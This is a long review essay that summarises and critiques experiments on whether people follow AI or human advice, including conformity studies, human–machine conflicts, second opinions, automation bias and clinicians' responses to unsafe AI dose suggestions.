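Two large reviews from 2025 support the idea that the task matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the decision doesn't seem to need personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, the evidence comes from more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found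 that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The size of the effect varied with the domain and with the name researchers gave the AI. Both reviews compare AI with humans in general, so they are only indirect evidence about groups.

### Whether to use advice, and how much

An average weight on advice can combine two decisions. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) propose that a person first decides whether to use the advice at all, which they call activation, and then how far to move, which they call integration. They tested this on four yes-or-no tasks with 436 people in the United States, who marked both their answer and their confidence on a single sliding scale. The advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, but the label attributed it to either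 humans or an AI. Both groups read that it was 80% accurate. The table shows how often people moved their answer by more than a trivial amount after seeing the advice.

| Task | AI advice | Human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a painting's period | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Recognise a city from a photograph | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Judge a person's income from census data | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Detect sarcasm in a written comment | 34.0% | 39.8% |

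The pattern matched participants' expectations. On average, they thought AI would do better at the first three tasks and people would do better at the sarcasm task. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that participants who changed their answers did not move significantly further towards one source than the other.

Suppose that everyone who uses advice moves 60% of the way towards it. On the paintings, the average weight would then be 0.31 for AI and 0.28 for people, and the gap would exist only because more people used the AI's advice. On the same assumption, Bogert's gap of 0.11 would mean that the algorithm label led about 18 more people in every 100 to use the advice. An organisation that wants people to weigh a source differently may therefore have to change their minds about whether it is worth consulting for the task.

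The role of expectations is less certain than the two-step pattern. When the researchers repeated the painting task and described the advice as 65% or 95% accurate, people's beliefs about which source would do better no longer consistently predicted whether they would use the advice. A stated accuracy figure may partly replace people's general impressions of humans and machines.

### Doctors and other professionals

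*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 86 intensive care doctors who prescribed for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each of 16 cases, a doctor chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Cases came with no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation.

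Doctors' doses shifted by a statistically significant amount when they saw the AI suggestion, but not when they saw their peers' doses. Fluid doses differed from the no-advice doses for the same patients by an average of 90 millilitres an hour with the AI suggestion (p = 0.002) and 70 with the peers' doses (p = 0.872). Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with the AI suggestion (p = 0.010) and 0.04 with the peers' doses (p = 0.201). Adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion made little difference.

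These figures don't show that the doctors trusted the AI more. The peers' doses were real prescriptions, so they did not match the AI's suggestions, and advice close to what a doctor already plans to do can't change her dose much. Suppose she would give 100 millilitres an hour, her peers give 110 and the AI suggests 250. If she adopts her peers' dose completely (a weight on advice of 1), she shifts by 10, but if she moves only a quarter of the way towards the AI's dose (a weight of 0.25), she shifts by 37.5. Nagendran and colleagues caution that the two kinds of suggestion are not directly comparable.

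The fact that one result was significant and the other was not is also weak evidence that the two differ. The average fluid shifts were 90 and 70, with standard deviations of more than 80. There is no agreed best dose for treating sepsis, so the study can't show whether following either source would have helped the patients.

Vodrahalli and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a patch of skin. The same AI model produced all the advice, but some of it was labelled as human. The dermatologists changed their answers after 29.7% of the suggestions labelled as AI and 29.8% of those labelled as human, and their accuracy rose by about six percentage points with either label. The study was small, and the supposedly human adviser was anonymous, whereas a second opinion in a clinic would usually come from a colleague whose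 record and temperament the dermatologist knows.

Professionals may also neglect both sources. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 lay people and 70 US national security professionals. On the three forecasting questions, the human advice was labelled as the average forecast of competitors in a forecasting tournament. The lay people gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted all advice and were less accurate than the lay people when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. That accuracy result rests on three events. One was whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and the company fell short by fewer than 4,000.

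### Does the pattern hold for language models?

Most of these experiments gave advice as only a number or a yes-or-no verdict, whereas a language model can explain itself and answer objections. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that conversation could help people judge an adviser's competence, but could also mislead them through rhetoric and appeals to authority.

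In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested advice given in live conversation. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a text chat with another participant, or no advice. They rated the model much more trustworthy than the human adviser, by nearly a full standard deviation, and its advice much more convincing. But average donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups, at £25.80 after advice from the model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice. When advisers named a sum, the model and the humans suggested almost the same amount on average, about £36, so a preference for either source could have had little effect on donations. The study also compared the model with one person rather than a group.

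*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants, in which experts ranked language models' advice on everyday well-being higher overall than the top-voted replies on the discussion site Reddit. A top-voted reply is only loosely a consensus, since one person writes it and others approve it. The studies also measured opinions of the advice, not whether anyone followed it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, likewise found that people did not systematically favour human answers over an algorithm's, on either objective or subjective economic questions.

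The favourable first impression that Logg and colleagues found therefore seems to extend to language models, and perhaps to more personal subjects than the older work on subjective tasks suggests. It is less clear whether this impression changes behaviour. None of these experiments repeats Bogert's comparison using a language model instead of the algorithm, or Dietvorst's test of what people do after they see the machine fail.

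## What do people do when a human majority and a machine give opposite advice?

A few studies, unlike those in the previous section, put humans and machines on opposite sides. In the most controlled of these, people leaned slightly towards the humans when every adviser was equally accurate. When accuracy differed, they usually followed the more accurate side. In surveys about medical care, people tended to side with whichever adviser warned of a danger.

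There is still little research on such conflicts, as the review *Advice from artificial intelligence* points out. Many of the studies asked people what they would do in an imagined situation, which is weaker evidence than a decision that affects someone's pay or a judgement that someone revises after seeing advice.

### Two reasons to follow a majority

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people go along with others. Informational influence means moving towards others' judgement because it is evidence about the truth. Normative influence means moving further towards it than that evidence justifies, for social reasons such as wanting approval. A junior doctor who drops her own diagnosis for one that two colleagues prefer may do so because she thinks they are more likely to be right, because she doesn't want to look foolish, or for both reasons.

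In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, the best-known on conformity, people judged the lengths of lines after others in the group had all given the same wrong answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), a study of advice from panels of AIs, reports that Asch's participants went along with the group on 37% of trials on average. The right answer was plain to see, so the group's opinion had little value as evidence.

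Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, object that most conformity experiments use a group that gives misleading answers, which makes following others look like a mistake even though it often helps. In their task, every piece of evidence had a known value, so they could use probability theory to calculate how much other people's decisions should influence someone. In their first experiment, people gave their own evidence more weight than other people's decisions, although they should have weighted the two equally.

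### When humans and machines are equally accurate

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) adapted this task to include machines. Sixty US adults without a computer science background played an assistant physician who had to decide whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. In each of 52 scenarios, they saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. The researchers told them that the symptom and each clinician pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time, and that the clinicians had independent information.

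Participants chose a diagnosis for each imaginary patient and rated their confidence in it. They earned a small bonus for each correct diagnosis, and another when their confidence was close to the true probability.

Under the odds rule, a source that is right two times out of three doubles the odds that its answer is correct, so participants only had to count the sources for and against each diagnosis, regardless of which were human. A diagnosis with one more source for it than against it is 67% likely to be right. With a lead of two it is 80% likely, and with a lead of three, 89%.

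Participants came fairly close to this. When one diagnosis was 89% likely, they chose it 90% of the time. But the kind of adviser made some difference, as the table shows for cases where at least one clinician agreed with the symptom.

| Clinicians who agreed with the symptom | Clinicians who disagreed | Chance that the symptom was right | Participants who went with the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
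| One human | Two AIs | 50% | 69% |
| One AI | Two humans | 50% | 57% |
| One human | One AI | 67% | 87% |
| One AI | One human | 67% | 81% |
| Two humans | One AI | 80% | 91% |
| Two AIs | One human | 80% | 85% |
| Two humans | None | 89% | 89% |
| Two AIs | None | 89% | 89% |

The first two rows of the table come closest to a human majority against a machine. When two humans contradicted the symptom and an AI, 43% of participants followed the humans. When two AIs contradicted the symptom and a human, 31% followed the AIs. This 12-point gap is the largest in the table, but the evidence was evenly balanced, so either choice was equally good and even a faint preference for humans could decide it. The six-point gap in the 80% cases was also statistically significant, while the gap in the 67% cases was not.

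To measure these preferences, Zhong and colleagues converted each participant's confidence into odds and fitted this equation:

**log odds of appendicitis = bias + (w₁ × own evidence) + (w₂ × human advice) + (w₃ × AI advice)**

Each source contributes log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is its accuracy, with a plus sign if it points to appendicitis and a minus sign if it points to the other disease. The three weights show how heavily participants relied on each kind of evidence. Someone who follows probability theory exactly gives each kind a weight of 1, and someone who ignores one kind gives it a weight of 0.

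The average weights were 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice. The difference between human and AI advice was small but statistically significant (p = 0.007). At these weights, seven human clinicians would have about as much influence as eight AI clinicians.

Participants' preference for their own evidence was about three times as large as their preference for humans over machines. This explains why more than half of them stayed with the symptom even when two humans opposed it and the odds were exactly even. A nurse in the story had reported the symptom to them, so it was only loosely "their own", and it was no more reliable than any of the diagnoses.

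### Social pressure or doubt?

Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap between 1.00 and 0.87 to normative influence, which they define as any extra weight people give to one of two equally valid sources, even without open pressure. The gap fits this definition almost automatically, so calling it normative doesn't show that it came from a wish for approval.

There are good reasons to doubt that social pressure played a part. The clinicians were abstract figures in a medical record, participants had no colleagues to impress, and they gave human advice exactly the weight it deserved. Social pressure could still have mattered if participants would otherwise have given the humans too little weight, as people often do with others' decisions in such tasks. But the simpler question is why participants gave the AI clinicians' advice less weight than it deserved.

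Mild doubt about the machines would explain the weight of 0.87, which is what we would expect from people who thought that each AI clinician was right 64.6% of the time instead of 66.7%. Participants learned the accuracy figure once, at the start, and may not have fully believed it or kept it in mind. Zhong and colleagues accept that participants might have considered human advice more valid. They also suggest that people may see several AIs as a single adviser but several humans as separate ones. This would often be sensible outside the experiment, because AI systems can share errors, but the instructions ruled it out here.

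In support of the social reading, Zhong and colleagues note that people respond to very slight social cues. In a similar imaginary medical task, Schöbel and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to diagnoses from higher-ranking doctors. But rank is an ambiguous cue, since people may assume that senior doctors are also more often right.

Another recent experiment found the opposite preference. In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) asked 354 people in South Korea to make judgements such as how many blue shapes a picture contained. Participants answered, saw four opinions and answered again. Everyone saw the same opinions, labelled either with ordinary Korean names or with the names of well-known AI services. Participants moved slightly further towards the opinions labelled as AI, and further towards opinions they rated as more credible.

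People's beliefs about who is good at the task seem more likely than the social influence of a human label to decide which source gets more weight. If that influence were strong, we would expect the human label to have had the advantage here too. Lee and colleagues also found that people who reported experiencing more social exclusion conformed less to AI, while exclusion had no clear relation to conformity with humans. They had expected exclusion to matter more for human opinions.

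Zhong and colleagues also claim that humans and AI had equivalent informational influence. They tested whether confidence rose with the evidence at the same rate when more of the advisers were AIs, and found no significant difference. Since a small study can easily miss a difference, they added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen bound.

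The result depends heavily on that bound. Zhong and colleagues began with 0.425 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, then doubled it to 0.85 because differences of this kind are harder to measure. On the scale of their data, the doubled bound was ±0.204. The 90% confidence interval, from −0.197 to 0.068, fell just within it, but the test would have failed with the original bound of about ±0.102. In their second experiment, the margin was even smaller, with an interval from −0.210 to 0.173 and a bound of ±0.212.

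When precision is low, researchers should recruit more people rather than tolerate a larger difference. Zhong and colleagues call the bound "lenient" and accept that they can't rule out small or medium-sized differences. The gap between 1.00 and 0.87 could easily be one of these. In that case, it would reflect a difference in informational influence, and the experiment would offer no evidence of normative influence.

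### When one side is more accurate

In real conflicts, the two sides are rarely equally accurate. In their second experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave 50 people 72 scenarios in which three advisers of one kind, human or AI, disagreed with one adviser of the other kind. Humans and AIs differed in accuracy in every scenario, with accuracies ranging from little better than chance to 99%, and participants saw these accuracies in bar charts each time.

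In one scenario, three AI clinicians with 65% accuracy diagnose sigmoid diverticulitis. A human clinician and the symptom, each with 55% accuracy, point to appendicitis. As before, 65% accuracy multiplies the odds by 1.857, while 55% accuracy multiplies them by only 1.222. The odds in favour of the AIs' diagnosis are therefore:

**(1.857 × 1.857 × 1.857) ÷ (1.222 × 1.222) = 6.40 ÷ 1.49 = 4.29 to 1**

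That is a probability of 4.29 ÷ 5.29, or 81%. Participants should have chosen the AIs' diagnosis and reported 81% confidence in it.

Across all the scenarios, participants followed the majority about 75% of the time when its members were more accurate than the lone adviser, but only about 32% of the time when they were less accurate. Participants clearly used the accuracy figures, because people who considered only the number of advisers on each side would have followed the majority equally often in both cases. Both rates were almost the same for human and AI majorities.

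They may even have paid too little attention to the number of advisers. Someone who always tried to follow the more accurate kind of adviser, but made a mistake a quarter of the time, would follow the majority in 75% of the first group of cases and 25% of the second, which is not far from what happened. That strategy fails when the less accurate advisers together outweigh the more accurate one. For example, three independent advisers with 65% accuracy who all agree outweigh one with 70% accuracy.

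The fitted weights fell sharply, to 0.72 for the symptom and about 0.30 for both human and AI advice. A weight of 0.30 means treating an adviser who is right 65% of the time as if they were right only about 55% of the time. In the example above, the weights imply that the average participant would be about 59% confident in the AIs' diagnosis instead of 81%, ignoring a slight general preference for appendicitis.

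Stronger evidence also did little to improve people's choices. They picked the likelier diagnosis 68% of the time both when it was 56% likely to be right and when it was 99% likely. In the 99% trials, people would have got about the same result by answering perfectly on a third of them and tossing a coin on the rest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that tracking so many accuracy figures overloaded people, though they did not test this. Boredom over 72 similar scenarios could have had the same effect. Disagreement itself may also have contributed, since earlier research on human advisers found that people give advice less weight when the advisers differ.

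The preference for humans no longer appeared. Zhong and colleagues think the charts may have drawn attention to accuracy and away from who was giving the advice. The result also fits the idea that the original gap came from doubt about the AIs' accuracy, since participants now saw the accuracy figure every time. But the experiment could easily have missed a preference of the same relative size. If people still gave AI advice 87% as much weight as human advice, the gap would be only about 0.04, less than the standard error of either weight.

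### Agreement in public and in private

Comparing what people say in front of a group with what they write down privately is a better test of social pressure. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 165 people in Russia. Participants faced 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. The rest heard answers from a human group, an AI that gave only its answer, or an AI that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people consider right.

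The human group was six actors on a video call who all gave the same scripted answers. The real participant spoke third from last. The AI was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, which a hidden assistant played. Each participant answered aloud and then filled in an individual form.

Lower scores on the study's measure mean more conformity. The scores were 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that gave none. The AI without reasons had significantly less influence than either of the others, which did not differ significantly. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons can influence moral judgements about as much as a human majority.

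The data support this only weakly. With about 40 people in each condition, the difference of 0.11 between the human group and the AI with reasons has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.3, so the human group's influence could have been considerably greater than the AI's or somewhat smaller. Venerina and colleagues also describe their measure as the distance from answers predicted from the control group, and treat a smaller distance as more conformity. But the control group answered freely, so a smaller distance should indicate independence. The ranking makes sense only if they measured the distance from the scripted answers instead.

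In the human condition, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote down, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without them. People seem to have told the group one thing while believing another, as normative influence predicts. In interviews, some participants in the human condition mentioned fear of judgement. One who had heard the AI without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

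Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's real opinions, perhaps lastingly. The match between spoken and written answers is consistent with real persuasion, but people who feel no pressure have no reason to give two different answers, even if no one has persuaded them. The written answers came right after the spoken ones, so we can't tell from them whether any change lasted. Each participant faced either people or an AI, so the study doesn't show which they would have followed if the two had disagreed.

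An apparent human consensus may not reflect what people believe. If members of a group agree aloud but disagree in private written answers, a machine that contradicts the group may be contradicting a view that few of them hold. Collecting opinions privately before a discussion would show how many members hold that view.

People may also feel some social pressure to agree with machines, as they do with other people, so they may not defer to machines purely on the evidence. *Turning off your better judgment* reports four studies in which 1,445 online workers classified simple images. Many followed wrong AI recommendations on images they could classify perfectly without help. Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI explained part of this effect, and people conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious real-life consequences.

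### What people say they would do

Some studies present a direct conflict but measure only what people intend to do. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, showed 804 people opposite recommendations about a share side by side, one from an algorithm called Invest-AI and the other from a group of analysts. For half the participants, the algorithm advised buying and the analysts advised selling, and for the other half the advice was reversed. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they intended to follow each recommendation.

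The average rating was 3.98 for the algorithm and 3.73 for the analysts, both just below the midpoint of 4. People were lukewarm about both sources and only slightly keener on the algorithm. They gave ratings but did not buy or sell anything.

People who were more willing to follow the algorithm also tended to be more willing to follow the analysts (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.37), even though nobody can follow advice to buy and advice to sell the same share at once. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a general openness to advice as well as a choice between the two sources. Consistent with this, people who were more willing to take financial risks gave higher ratings to both.

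Pal and colleagues found that attitudes made the largest difference. People who liked algorithms rated their intention to follow this one at 4.71, compared with 2.98 among those who didn't. People with a favourable view of human experts rated their intention to follow the analysts at 4.42, compared with 2.99 among the rest. But this finding is close to circular, because participants who agree that using algorithms for investment decisions is a good idea have nearly said that they would like to follow one. They also answered both sets of questions in the same sitting.

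Somewhat less predictably, the people most eager to follow the algorithm, even when human experts contradicted it, were those who liked both algorithms and experts (4.80).

Stated preferences can also change once people see the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, a study of 642 people, participants who had not yet seen any advice preferred to rely on AI in 27.4% of ethical dilemmas, compared with 46.8% among those who saw good advice with its source labelled. Surveys that ask people in advance whether they would trust a machine over a person may therefore underestimate how often they will side with the machine.

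In an older experiment, Wang, Molina and Sundar (*When expert recommendation contradicts peer opinion*, 2020) showed people a website that rated photographs for business profiles. An expert reviewer, either human or AI, disagreed with the site's other users about a photograph. The experiment had 353 participants, according to Penn State's account of the study, *AI advice as influential as humans', but positive crowd opinion still overpowers*.

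The AI reviewer influenced people's opinions of the photograph as much as the human expert did. Whether the expert or the crowd was positive mattered more than whether the expert was human. An expert who liked a photograph could win people over, but one who criticised a photograph that the crowd liked had much less effect, whether human or AI. But a human expert's negative review carried more weight when the expert came from the participant's own country than when the expert's nationality was unknown.

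The crowd here was made up of ordinary users, and whether a photograph looks good has no correct answer. Trusting a favourable opinion also carries little risk, since the worst outcome is a poor profile picture. When a mistake could harm someone's health, people seem to give more weight to bad news.

### When one side warns of a danger

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. The more worrying reading was a 9-millimetre nodule (a small lump) with a 5% to 15% risk of cancer, which called for another kind of scan immediately. The less worrying one was a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1% to 2% risk, which called for a repeat scan in six months. Each participant read one of four versions of the results and chose what to do next.

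| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Participants who chose the radiologist's option |
|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | None | 63.0% |
| Wait six months | Wait six months | 63.3% |
| Wait six months | Scan now | 47.9% |
| Scan now | Wait six months | 64.5% |

When the AI and the radiologist disagreed, most participants followed the more worrying reading. Just over half chose the immediate scan when only the AI's reading was worrying, and nearly two thirds did when only the radiologist's was.

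The AI's warning raised the share of participants who wanted an immediate scan by about 15 percentage points, from 37% when a radiologist alone advised waiting to 52% when the AI disagreed. The effect of the AI's reassurance is unknown, because no group saw a radiologist recommend an immediate scan without an AI opinion. With the AI contradicting that recommendation, 64.5% followed it, and the share might have been well above that without the AI.

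People also rated the radiologist lower as a provider, and were less willing to recommend the radiologist, when the radiologist advised waiting and the AI did not. When the radiologist was more worried than the AI, there was no such effect on average, but people who generally prefer more medical care agreed more with the radiologist, while people who prefer less care agreed less. Madanay and colleagues warn that radiologists might recommend unnecessary tests to avoid losing patients' confidence.

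People who side with the warning don't necessarily trust its source more. A participant could believe the radiologist and still want the scan, because a missed cancer can be bad enough to justify a test that is probably unnecessary. The participants were members of the public making imagined choices, and most would probably not qualify for lung screening. A frightened patient might react more strongly.

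Yousef, Shdeifat and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, surveyed 353 medical students and 172 eye doctors in Jordan about elective surgery to correct vision. Most sided with whichever source advised against the operation, which is often the cautious advice in elective surgery. When clinicians recommended the operation and an AI advised against it, 77% said they would follow the AI (79% of the students and 72% of the doctors). When the AI recommended it and clinicians advised against it, 91% sided with the clinicians.

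Yousef and colleagues conclude that people trust AI mainly as a safeguard against risk. But respondents favoured not operating in both cases, so caution about surgery may explain most of the apparent shift from the AI to the clinicians. The remaining difference, between 77% and 91%, suggests some extra trust in clinicians. The respondents were volunteers reacting to brief hypothetical cases, and the doctors among them were not responsible for a real patient.

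The students' and doctors' general preference for human expertise did not predict these reactions well. When asked whether they expected better results from human expertise or from AI recommendations, 90% of the students and 94% of the doctors chose human expertise. Yet most of them sided with the AI when it was the one advising against an operation.

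## Do second opinions and group discussion correct a bad recommendation?

Someone who doubts a machine's recommendation can ask a colleague, consult another program or discuss it in a group, hoping to catch any mistake. In experiments, second opinions make people follow advice less often whether it is right or wrong, so decisions improve little or not at all. Group discussion can help more when members know different facts, but they often fail to share them.

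### A second opinion next to the machine's

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which US online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews with advice from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, a control group saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw a verdict from a worker in a pilot study, chosen for having agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

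The second opinion made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong verdicts but more likely to reject its right ones. With the peers who agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, over 20 reviews the fall in over-reliance adds about 0.6 of a correct answer and the rise in under-reliance removes about 0.9. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

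People treated disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI, whether or not the AI was right. When one of the 77% peers contradicted the AI, the odds that a participant would side with the AI were about 70% lower than in the control group if the AI was right and 68% lower if it was wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the rate of agreement as a rough gauge of the AI's quality instead of working out who was right about each review.

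The second opinions were also poor. Lu and colleagues report how often the peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so these rates also give the peers' own accuracy. It was about 72% for the workers who agreed with the AI most, 52% for the middle group and 42% for those who agreed least. When the last group contradicted the AI, the AI was right 74% of the time, so participants would have done best to ignore that group. A second radiologist should be a far better check on a mammography program than these workers were on the AI.

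In the second experiment, 516 people saw second opinions labeled as coming from either another worker or another AI. The label had no significant effect on reliance. Accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group in two of the four versions, and it was not significantly higher in any of them.

The third experiment let 336 participants request a second opinion by pressing a button, but only 75 ever did. The 31 who consulted the 77% peers accepted 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for similar people in the control group, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the most hopeful result of the three experiments but the weakest evidence, because people who chose to ask differed from those who didn't, and matching them on a questionnaire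 can't remove every difference. Those who asked were also only slightly more likely to do so when the AI was wrong.

### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether several AI advisers are better than one. They recruited 260 people through a crowdsourcing site to make 50 yes-or-no predictions about someone's income, a defendant's risk of reoffending or a speed-dater's wish to meet a partner again. Participants answered, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases.

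People with three advisers did better than people with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% and 64%), but not on the reoffending task. People with five advisers did not do significantly better than people with one on any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so this doesn't establish that five advisers are worse than three. The AI advisers had also learned from samples of the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, which would limit how much more advisers could help.

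The split within a panel had a much larger effect than the panel's size. The table shows how often people gave up their first answer when most of the five AIs disagreed with it.

| Prediction | Five to none | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter significantly reduced switching on reoffending and dating, but not on income. Tsuchiya and Baba interpret this partly as relief from pressure to conform. But someone who felt no pressure should also switch less, because a four-to-one vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous one. Participants' reports of how much pressure they had felt were significantly related to switching in only one of the nine groups.

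Unanimity was a useful signal, since panels that agreed tended to be right. Otherwise, people showed little ability to tell a correct majority from a mistaken one. On the income task with three AIs, the switch rate was 90% and the hold rate 21% for unanimous panels, compared with 46% and 60% for split ones. The two rates add up to 111% for unanimous panels and 106% for split ones, barely above the 100% that tossing a coin would give. On the other two tasks, the sums ranged from 91% to 106%. A split panel mostly led people to keep their first answers, right or wrong. Their final answers were still more accurate than their first ones after votes of two to one and four to one, but not after votes of three to two.

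### Two people at the controls

In those experiments, one person weighed the advice and decided alone. Airlines instead have two people watch the same instruments, so that each can catch what the other misses. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of this arrangement in which 48 students flew a simulated aircraft alone and 96 flew in pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

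On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If two people each miss an event 31% of the time, independently of each other, both will miss it only about 10% of the time. A pair who watched as carefully as two people working alone would have missed about 0.6 of the six events.

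The co-pilots could not watch all the time, because Skitka also gave them 75 multiplication problems to stand in for navigation and radio work. Another likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task, since each person can assume that someone else is watching. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

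People may make the same assumption about a machine. In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the automated aid. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. A student in a pair could therefore leave the watching to the partner, the aid or both. Loafing is a plausible explanation, but the crew experiment did not test it directly because it did not measure effort.

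Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students who had the usual training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, nor did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. No training reduced the number of missed events.

These students had not practised checking each other, as professional crews do. A companion NASA simulation also found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots, but no pilots flew alone, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped.

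### Unsafe doses in intensive care

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose drug and fluid doses before and after seeing an AI suggestion. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves; four were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The doctors then said whether they would stop the suggested dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

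The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. They showed much better judgement than the film reviewers did when given wrong advice, but their task was probably easier because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had already chosen doses of their own.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure: 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. This includes cases where a doctor didn't stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assume the colleague would most likely have rejected the advice, but no senior colleague took part. The doctors had also wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw the AI's suggestion, so a request for help doesn't show that they had noticed a danger. Still, requests were more common after unsafe suggestions (57%) than after safe ones (36%), so bad advice did lead some doctors to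 look for help.

After one of the two unsafe suggestions, the nurse, who was the only colleague present, made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six doctors kept to their decision, but the nurse persuaded two junior doctors to accept an unsafe dose they had stopped. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward, where the colleague might be a trusted friend or the doctor's boss.

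In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 of these doctors looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the suggestion itself. The doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations beside it, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues add that doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more when the suggestion was unsafe than when it was safe.

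The doctors may therefore have recognised an unsafe dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen, without investigating further. A colleague can make the same comparison after examining the patient, but not after hearing only the machine's suggestion.

### Facts that never reach the discussion

Unlike a second opinion, a meeting lets people combine facts that only some of them know, but groups often do this badly. Psychologists study the problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know separately.

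In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The members' information pointed to different candidates, so they had to share their private ratings to identify the best one.

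Without help, all three members chose the right candidate in only 15 of 46 groups (33%). On average, these groups mentioned only 1.7 of the six private ratings for that candidate. Drawing on earlier research, Córdova and colleagues explain that members lose track of the details, quiet people keep what they know to themselves, and the group settles on an early favourite before weighing the alternatives.

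A machine's recommendation could easily become that early favourite. If a meeting opens with the program's recommendation and two people agree, a third who knows of evidence against it may decide the evidence isn't worth mentioning. The job-candidate groups received no recommendation, so the experiment did not test this.

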